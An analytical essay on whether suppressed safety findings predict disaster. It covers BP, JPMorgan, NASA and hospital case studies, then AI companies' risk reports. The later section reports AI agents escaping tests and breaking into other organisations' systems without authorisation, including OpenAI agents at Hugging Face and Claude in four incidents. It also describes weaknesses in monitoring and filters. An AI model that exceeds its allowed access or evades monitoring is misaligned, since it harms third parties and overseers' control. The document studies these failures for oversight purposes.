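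BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that a misleading measure changed a decision. Even perfect reporting of injuries would not have helped, because injury rates were a poor measure of the danger at the site.

Bonuses probably made the problem worse. The share of process safety tasks that the refinery completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the decline followed a 2003 decision to drop this measure from the bonus formula.

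BP also paid for an independent review led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, as Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. It found "material deficiencies" at all five of the company's US refineries, according to the CSB. The panel also warned that time without a major accident can breed complacency (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The explosion happened at only one of the five refineries, so the absence of a disaster would have been poor evidence that the others were safe.

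### JPMorgan: a new model and half the risk

Banks can check their risk estimates more often than refineries can because they calculate their gains and losses every day. A common estimate is *value at risk*, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If the one-day value at risk is $66 million at the 95% level, the model predicts losses of more than $66 million on five days in 100, but the figure doesn't show how much larger those losses could be.

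In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, exceeded its limit for value at risk. At the end of the month it switched to a new model for calculating it. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report, the office's value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the portfolio had not become any safer. From January to March, the office's traders increased their net position in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay, from $51 billion to $157 billion. By the end of 2012 they had lost at least $6.2 billion.

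Comparing the new model with the old one is a fairer measure of its error than dividing that loss by $66 million. The division would exaggerate the error, because the loss built up over months and value at risk covers one day. In May the bank returned to the old model and raised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. But on 10 April alone the office lost about $400 million, three times even the old model's January figure and six times the new one's.

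JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff had run the new model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility the model measured. The inquiry reported that staff sincerely thought the old model overstated the risk, but that the new model's reviewers felt pressure to approve it quickly. The Senate subcommittee put more emphasis on the office's wish for a lower figure. Both accounts can be true, since people who want a lower figure have little reason to recheck the formula that produced one.

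Some information was missing here too, because traders had valued their positions too favourably. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. But the January drop in the risk estimate came from the model, since the two versions gave such different results for the same portfolio. In February, another of the bank's risk measures was much more alarming and indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but the office's chief market risk officer thought the numbers looked like "garbage".

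An organisation can also improve its figures by changing what counts as a failure. Feynman found that NASA had done this with turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. America's aviation regulator treated a cracked blade as a failure, and many of the shuttle's blades had cracked. NASA came to count only complete breaks, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time, but doubted that NASA knew this well enough.

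### Why checking the model fails for rare catastrophes

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules for banks, introduced a standard test for value-at-risk models called *backtesting*. A bank compares its actual result on each of 250 trading days, roughly a year, with the model's one-day value at risk at the 99% level. A day when the loss exceeds that figure is an *exception*. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

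Under the 1996 rules, a bank multiplied its value at risk by a factor of at least 3 to work out how much capital it had to hold. The factor rose with the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

Even for such common events, a year of data is weak evidence of whether a model is correct. If exceptions are independent, a correct model will leave the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should will stay in it 44% of the time. A stricter limit would flag more bad models but also more good ones.

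The test also ignores the size of the losses. If value at risk is $66 million, a loss of $67 million and a loss of $6 billion each count as one exception. The test relies on honest accounts too, because a trader can hide an exception by overvaluing a position.

Risk estimates for rare catastrophes are much harder to check. An organisation that puts its chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 per operation, when it is really 1 in 1,000, still has a 78% chance of completing 250 operations without a disaster. An organisation needs about 3*N* operations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a risk is no higher than 1 in *N*. NASA's managers would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support their figure of 1 in 100,000, which would have taken more than 60,000 years at the shuttle's average rate of 135 flights in 30 years.

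An organisation cannot wait that long, and its equipment and staff would change in the meantime anyway. It has to rely on more frequent warning signs, such as damaged seals or small releases from a vent stack. These can reveal a danger much sooner than disasters can, but they are easier to leave out of the record. Three of the eight incidents before the Texas City explosion, for example, were in no BP database.

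## Does burying findings predict failure, or only appear to afterwards?

Inquiries into disasters nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored or hid. Sceptics doubt that this means much, because investigators seldom look for similar warnings in organisations that had no accident, and already know the outcome when they judge how clear each warning was.

### Ten disasters and ten ignored warnings

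Suppose ten of an industry's 1,000 chemical plants have a disaster within ten years. Investigators search their files and find that managers at all ten had ignored a serious warning. How alarming this is depends on how many of the other 990 plants had done the same, but the investigators never visited them. The table shows two possibilities.

| | Plants that ignored a serious warning | Disasters among them | Plants that ignored none | Disasters among them |
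|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring warnings is common | 900 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Ignoring warnings is rare | 100 | 10 | 900 | 0 |

Inquiries into disasters at ten of 1,000 plants might find that all ten plants had ignored a warning. To judge whether ignoring warnings affects safety, we also need to know how many of the 1,000 had ignored one. If 900 had, there is a 35% chance that all ten disasters would be among them even if ignoring warnings made no difference. If only 100 had, that chance is less than one in a billion, so ignoring warnings, or something associated with it, almost certainly affects safety.

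An ignored warning is also a poor predictor of disaster in both cases. Even when ignoring warnings is rare, 90 of the 100 plants that ignored them had no disaster. Burying findings could therefore make a disaster much more likely and still usually not lead to one.

Real organisations seem closer to the first row. Most of the employees Morrison and Milliken interviewed had kept a concern to themselves, and the Baker Panel found serious deficiencies at all five of BP's US refineries, only one of which exploded. After an accident, investigators commonly find that people had departed from written rules. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, point out that such departures are often part of normal work, so finding one does not show that it contributed to the accident.

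The space shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time and just over 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). If one of those parts had failed at random, investigators would have had a good chance of finding a signed waiver in which NASA accepted the risk. The waiver for Challenger's booster joints is therefore weak evidence that anyone should have foreseen the accident. The joint damage that exceeded Thiokol's predictions is better evidence, though a fair test would count how many other waived parts had also suffered more damage than predicted.

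Large numbers of reports create the same problem. Macrae (2007), in *Analyzing Near-Miss Events*, studied a large airline whose safety investigators handled about 8,000 incident reports a year, any of which might point to a serious risk. Suppose one report in 1,000 happens to resemble a warning of a particular kind of accident. The airline will then receive about eight such reports a year, and an inquiry into that kind of accident will almost certainly find some.

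Looking only at failures can also hide a real connection. Before Challenger's last launch, managers compared O-ring temperatures only for flights with damage, which hid the link between cold and damage. The sceptics are therefore right that disaster inquiries cannot measure how much buried findings raise the risk, but the effect could still be large.

### How much hindsight changes a judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement in experiments first published in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper, describes how students read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. There were five groups of 20 students, one of which did not know how the war had ended. Each of the other four read an extra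 sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received false information.

| Outcome | Estimate by students who did not know the outcome | Estimate by students who believed this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

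Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four stories. In all of them, the outcome that students believed had happened seemed more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome students believed in also affected which facts they thought had mattered. In another group that read about the war, those who believed the British had won gave an average importance of 5.8 out of 7 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1, and those who did not know the outcome gave it 4.3. Investigators may make the same error when they pick out the warning that mattered from hundreds of documents.

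Trying to ignore the outcome helped very little. In a second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome but had to answer as if they had not. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who did not know it. In a third, 94 students guessed what other, uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. Their task resembles that of an investigator working out how a danger looked to a manager at the time.

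FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this research and two failures. The success, a 2021 study of 890 people by Chen and colleagues, found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, has such a similar title and result that it may be the same experiment.

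Hindsight bias probably exists, but its size is uncertain. In Fischhoff's experiments, learning an outcome about doubled its apparent odds on average. Doubling a risk of 1 in 1,000 makes it only 1 in 500, which is not enough to make a routine memo look like an obvious warning. The distortion may be larger after a real disaster. Fischhoff found a stronger effect for unlikely outcomes, and Reiman and Rollenhagen note that people become less willing to blame chance as an accident becomes more serious.

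Hindsight is a good reason to distrust an inquiry's opinion of how obvious a danger was, but a much weaker reason to doubt that somebody hid a finding. Knowing the outcome cannot change the wording of a dated memo or an instruction to cancel a test.

### Accidents that honesty would not prevent

Some accidents may occur without any earlier finding that could have been buried. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Perrow argued that technologies with two properties will have accidents however well people run them. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to step in. When a system has both, small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before the operators know what is happening.

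Perrow thought extra safety devices often make matters worse by adding complexity. Engineers had added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be extremely serious.

A group of researchers replied by studying what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Their examples included two US aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They attributed the good records to agreement that safety matters as much as performance, careful learning from near misses, plenty of backups, and authority for junior staff to act in a crisis, such as the power of even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier to call off a landing.

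If researchers who study high-reliability organisations are right, people who attend to bad news can run dangerous technology safely. But they chose organisations for their success, which creates the same problem as choosing them for their failure. Unless they also looked for the same habits in organisations with bad records, they could not tell whether the habits made the difference. Dulac and colleagues add that one definition of high reliability is very easy to meet. It requires an organisation to have avoided catastrophe on tens of thousands of occasions when one could have happened, and they find it hard to think of any organisation that does not meet it.

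Their main objection is that the systems in these studies are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. The people who run these systems also know almost everything about the technology, whereas after two decades NASA still did not fully understand why foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank.

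Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because he treats backups as the only way to make a system safer. Designers can remove a hazard, separate parts that might interact, or limit the harm. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking.

This is a good reply to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but the remedy it offers is better design rather than greater honesty. Dulac and colleagues describe an accident in which nobody seems to have had a finding to hide. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced stray signals. The software registered these as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as intended, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

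Somebody had identified a specific danger before the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima and the losses of the 737 MAX aircraft and the Titan, so Perrow's theory does not explain them well. But people who write about suppression tend to choose cases with well-documented warnings, and those cases cannot show what share of all accidents were preceded by a warning. A single accident can also fit more than one theory. Barkett and colleagues read Three Mile Island, Perrow's own example, as normalisation of deviance, because its operators had for years handled small faults with informal workarounds that became standard practice. They consider this reading compatible with Perrow's account.

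### Hospitals where better teams reported more errors

Hospitals have many similar units and frequent errors, so they are a better place than space agencies to look for evidence that doesn't start from a disaster. In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer medication errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the study, which covered eight units at two teaching hospitals over six months. Investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their teams.

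Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days across the units. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74 on a scale from −1 to 1. Edmondson thought this was because staff in these units were more willing to report mistakes. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking largely matched the error counts, with one clear exception.

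Comparing errors by how investigators learned of them also supports this explanation. The correlation with good coaching was 0.79 for errors known only through voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts. If well-led teams had made many more mistakes, the second correlation should have been higher too. With only eight units, though, the difference could be due to chance, and Edmondson acknowledged that the data could not separate the errors people made from those that were detected.

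Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, interpret error reports the opposite way. They developed a questionnaire about safety habits in nursing units and treated fewer reported errors as a sign that those habits work. In the earlier illustration, reports depend on the problem rate *p* and the reporting rate *r*. Edmondson attributes differences between units mainly to *r*, while Vogus and Sutcliffe attribute them to *p*. Both could be right about the units they studied, but a count of reports alone cannot show whether they are.

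Larger studies have compared incident reporting with deaths. PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, summarises an analysis of all the incident reports in the UK's national system. Hospitals with more reports had neither higher nor lower death rates, but they had better survey results on safety culture and faced fewer legal claims. Richardson, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Are we reporting enough, or too much?*, also found no association between incident reporting and measures of avoidable deaths.

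These results count against the idea that low reporting predicts deaths, but they do not show that suppression is harmless. A hospital that has few incidents and reports most of them can file as many reports as one that has many incidents and hides most of them, so comparing only the number of reports would not distinguish them. To test whether suppression matters, researchers would have to estimate how many incidents each hospital had, for example from patients' charts.

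The link with legal claims is also hard to interpret. Openness might reduce claims by preventing harm, but frequent claims might also lead a hospital to discourage its staff from writing things down, as Meta's lawyers allegedly did.

### Thirty-three studies of normalised danger

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2013 analysis by Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues of the anomalies that NASA recorded on shuttle missions. The number of reported anomalies fell in the years before the loss of Challenger, and again before the loss of Columbia. Dillon and colleagues thought that most of the problems had probably persisted, but that people had seen them so often without serious harm that they no longer regarded them as anomalies.

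Hamlin's later estimates support this explanation for Challenger, because they show the shuttle's risk hardly fell over its first 25 flights. The explanation is weaker for Columbia, because NASA had made real improvements by then. Anomaly reports probably also fall in many programmes that never have a disaster, as engineers learn which anomalies are harmless. Two accidents at one agency are too few to establish how often a drop in reports is a bad sign.

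The review covers 33 papers on normalisation of deviance in dangerous industries. In February 2021, Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for that phrase and for "risk normalization", and found 147 papers. They excluded papers that were unavailable, off topic or unclear about the idea, and four that discussed only the shuttle disasters. Fourteen of the remaining papers were about healthcare, nine about energy and process industries such as chemicals, and ten about other settings, including railways, aviation and firefighting.

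The papers are broadly consistent with Vaughan's account of how danger comes to seem normal. Most of the healthcare papers describe pressure to produce. For example, staff disconnected a patient's monitors early to free the operating theatre.

The review by Sedlar and colleagues is much weaker evidence than Barkett and colleagues suggest when they cite it as consistent evidence of these processes in every industry it examined. Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that already used the theory. There would be few such papers about an industry where people rarely came to accept danger, so they could not have counted that industry as evidence against the theory.

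The papers also contain little new data. Sedlar and colleagues class 13 of the 33 as conceptual, and many others examine accidents or malpractice claims, where something had already gone wrong. From the review's descriptions, none compares organisations that had an accident with similar ones that did not. Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge that the model they built from these papers is untested, that only one person coded the material, and that the field badly needs experiments.

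A few of the papers did study ordinary work. Researchers who observed and interviewed train drivers found that drivers on some journeys passed one caution signal after another without reaching a clear one, so the signals became much less effective as warnings. Experienced pilots described growing used to flying in bad weather. These findings are useful evidence that people come to accept danger, because they were not collected to explain a disaster. They also support the sceptics, since most of these trains and aircraft arrived safely.

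### What a fair comparison would need

A single case can show that a buried finding contributed to an accident. If a depot manager hides a corroded brake line and the line fails, causing a crash, the concealment helped to cause it, even if many other managers have hidden similar faults without an accident. Investigators need only show that the owner would have repaired the line if the manager had reported it. Some real cases may not pass this test. Japan's Supreme Court reasoned that a seawall based on TEPCO's 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the tsunami that struck Fukushima.

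Single cases cannot show how much suppression raises the risk of disaster in general. Barkett and colleagues concede this about their examples, which they chose because the records were so full. Edmondson's study is moderately good evidence that people report more errors to leaders they find open. None of the research on hospitals, the shuttle or normalised danger measured how many findings each of a set of organisations buried and then tracked which organisations had disasters.

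Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose the chance of a disaster over ten years is 1% at plants that report findings honestly and 2% at plants that bury many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 plants of each kind. If they counted smaller fires and leaks instead, and the chances were 10% and 20%, about 200 of each would be enough. But they would need to get these counts from outside sources, such as fire service records, because a plant that buries findings may also fail to report its fires. They would also have to choose events that reflect the danger of a disaster, unlike the injuries counted at Texas City.

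Even a clear difference in accident rates would not prove that suppression was the cause. A company that is short of money may both hide faults and skip repairs, and its plants might explode just as often if it disclosed the faults. Researchers could test this better if a new law forced some companies to disclose their findings several years before others. An earlier fall in accidents at those companies would suggest that suppression had contributed, provided the law did not also bring more inspectors or money for repairs.

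A smaller study could start from disasters if it also included organisations that had none. For each plant that exploded, researchers could pick several similar plants that did not, collect the same kinds of documents from the same years, and remove anything that revealed which plant had exploded. Reviewers could then judge how many findings each plant had buried without being influenced by hindsight. The results would show how common burying is among plants that did not explode.

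The hardest part would be getting the documents. Courts and inquiries can force a company to open its files after a disaster, but as Barkett and colleagues note, organisations that have not failed withhold theirs. The FAA could compare Alaska's jackscrews with other airlines' because it had the power to order inspections of aircraft that had not crashed. A regulator making the same comparison for buried findings would need the power to search the internal records of companies that had done nothing to attract an investigation.

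## What the record shows about companies that develop AI

The public record on companies that develop AI comes from former employees, journalists, a few outside reviewers and the companies' own reports, not from a search of that kind. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Neither has caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or the 737 MAX crashes, so the record can show whether a company has been wrong about its own risk, but not how often such errors lead to disaster.

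### Four mechanisms from older accidents

Barkett and colleagues make the most direct case that AI companies resemble NASA and Boeing. They draw four mechanisms from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and argue that these companies now show all four at once.

| Mechanism | Older example | Claim about AI companies | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger's launch schedule | People who urge caution have to prove there is a danger | Mostly general writing about AI races |
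| False assurance from past success | Safe flights with damaged O-rings | Each release without a disaster lowers the standard for the next | Research on what AI benchmarks fail to detect |
| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island who could not tell what the reactor was doing | Safety researchers' concerns do not reach the people who decide | Statements by researchers who resigned |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety rules | The companies' published policies |

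The claim about oversight has the best support because anyone can read the policies. But "erosion" is an odd word here, because AI companies developed with hardly any regulatory oversight to erode. The FAA, by contrast, had supervised Boeing for decades before it came to rely on Boeing's staff.

The claim about production pressure is much closer to pure analogy. AI companies do compete, but Barkett and colleagues also call the shift in the burden of proof at these companies "structurally identical" to NASA's. The evidence for NASA's shift is sworn testimony about one telephone call. Of the four works Barkett and colleagues cite for AI companies, three date from 2018 or earlier, so those three cannot describe how any current model came to be released.

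Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders left OpenAI and described its failings in public. Barkett and colleagues look for cases where standards slip because nothing visibly goes wrong, and they find this pattern in several such accounts. The accounts are first-hand, but they come from people who were unhappy enough to leave.

Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun", and that the resignations and the changes to safety policies would look the same if the companies were simply learning. An engineer can measure an eroded O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning. They also accept that people at AI companies think about these risks far more than people at NASA or Boeing did, but reply that awareness does not help if the organisation stays the same. They admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

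Changes to a company's safety policy suggest that it is learning if they follow new information about safety, and that it is normalising danger if they follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive.

### A threshold that changed

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds at which the company plans stronger precautions. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a regular assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, lists two thresholds that the company had changed since the first edition in February. One concerns new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), this threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.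 Anthropic wrote in August that its models might give these people significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

They might well have met it under the old wording. NASA's reviewers similarly loosened their standard for O-ring damage, and in both cases the people responsible recorded the change openly.

But the old wording was vague enough that a good textbook might have qualified, and a company could sensibly want a clearer test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a leading AI company's model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He accepts some revisions, but thinks companies need far better reasons to revise a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

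This change looks more like normalisation of deviance than anything else on the record. But it is only one revision, and the test Barkett and colleagues propose needs a long series of revisions, with dates and reasons.

### OpenAI's economic research

The allegation closest to suppression came in December 2025, when *WIRED* reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. According to *WIRED*, at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left partly because of this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

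OpenAI rejects this description. A spokesman told *WIRED* that the team rigorously studies the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause, and that the company had expanded the team's scope since appointing its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world also has to build solutions.

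If the four people are right, OpenAI kept unwelcome results from the public but not from its own leaders. Kwon evidently knew what the researchers were worried about. OpenAI would then be roughly where Meta allegedly was in 2020, still knowing more than outsiders did. It could come to know less if the economists who want to study job losses leave and nobody replaces them, but two departures are thin evidence that this is happening. The complaint is also weaker than the allegations against Meta, because it concerns a general change of attitude more than a particular blocked study.

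### Filters that were off for eleven months

Nobody seems to have noticed most of the other errors on the record. Anthropic runs automatic filters on its more capable models to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so a dangerous request would not have alerted anybody.

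In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It listed manual vetting of users who were exempt from the filters as one of the protections. At the time, tens of thousands of contractors were exempt, and outside vendors had vetted them, many without any screening that could have stopped someone planning to make such a weapon. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk to "low".

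This is an unusually clear example of divergence, because the same company published both the mistaken estimate and the correction. How much harm the gap could have done is less clear. Anthropic had one of its models check every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

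The evidence is weakest for the red-teaming group. Anthropic acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of its vendors, where dangerous questions would have looked like ordinary work. Reviewers read 30 of the group's 378 conversations and found no misuse. If they could reliably recognise misuse, it is unlikely that more than about 35 of the 378 involved it. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That may well be right, but the sample alone doesn't establish it.

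Probative blindness explains the gap better than concealment or habituation. There is no sign that anyone hid the gap, and people cannot get used to a danger they have not seen. Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for ways round the filters and had run attacks of its own. Such tests measure how hard a filter is to fool, but not whether it is switched on for everybody, so good results would have raised confidence in a protection that did not apply to 50,000 people.

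Anthropic sensibly concluded that the discovery meant "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". After an outside tip in April 2026, the company confirmed another problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

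### The incident that the first search missed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' computers without permission.

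Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that that search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. To report quickly, the company had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents overlooked a set that also involved internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in setting up the test had left it connected.

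The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model on which the February risk report focused. So when Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", its files contained a relevant incident that nobody had read. None of these incidents had been reported, though nobody had suppressed anything.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts and having Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of a search method. A method that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, and more often if its designers had the known incidents in mind.

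Anthropic's case for low risk depends partly on the claim that its monitoring would reveal widespread misbehaviour. Mowshowitz questions this claim because the company did not notice these break-ins until another company's accident led it to look back.

There is also a hint of normalisation here. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two tendencies in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the documents it publishes with new models. But those documents record many faults, much as the shuttle had thousands of waivers, and the earlier mention of these two does not show that anyone had stopped worrying about them.

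### A survey that could barely register bad news

Anthropic's risk reports also cover *automated research and development*, the danger that AI takes over scientific research, especially on AI itself, and speeds it up beyond anyone's control. In February the company rated this risk "very low". It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had become too capable for most of its tests.

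METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who privately put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at zero. Staff also read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

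Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. The company said they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone applied strong pressure. Still, the company questioned only the worrying answers, which Rae and Alexander say is one way safety work fails.

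METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low because AI could not fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Claude was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic was therefore right about the danger in February, but its evidence would not have shown a higher risk if there had been one. The survey is a good example of weak safety work, and a company that kept using it as its models improved would eventually be misled.

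### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the answer was much closer. Under Anthropic's policy, the company meets the threshold for this risk when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's indicators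 implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning, not as a sign that the danger has arrived.

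Someone who read only the public version would have thought that the warning had not gone off, while the private version showed that the company wasn't sure. An investigator looking for evidence of suppression would look for a private account more worrying than the published one, and this is the closest example from Anthropic. But the gap is small, the company itself gave the private version to METR, and the doubts did reach its own leaders. The closest parallel is Columbia, where the engineers' uncertainty was lost as their result went up to the mission's managers, though here it was lost between the company and the public.

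METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the review. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also describes October, so it cannot prove that the August wording was wrong about July.

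Honest error is a reasonable explanation for much of the underestimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and METR had no product to protect. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that it already had. On 10 November, less than three months after publishing the words "not yet", the company amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

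### Two reviews of the misalignment section

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models will act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". It gave the recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, but added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

Two reviews of this section had very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for METR. They used only the company's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but they are unlikely to discover what the company left out.

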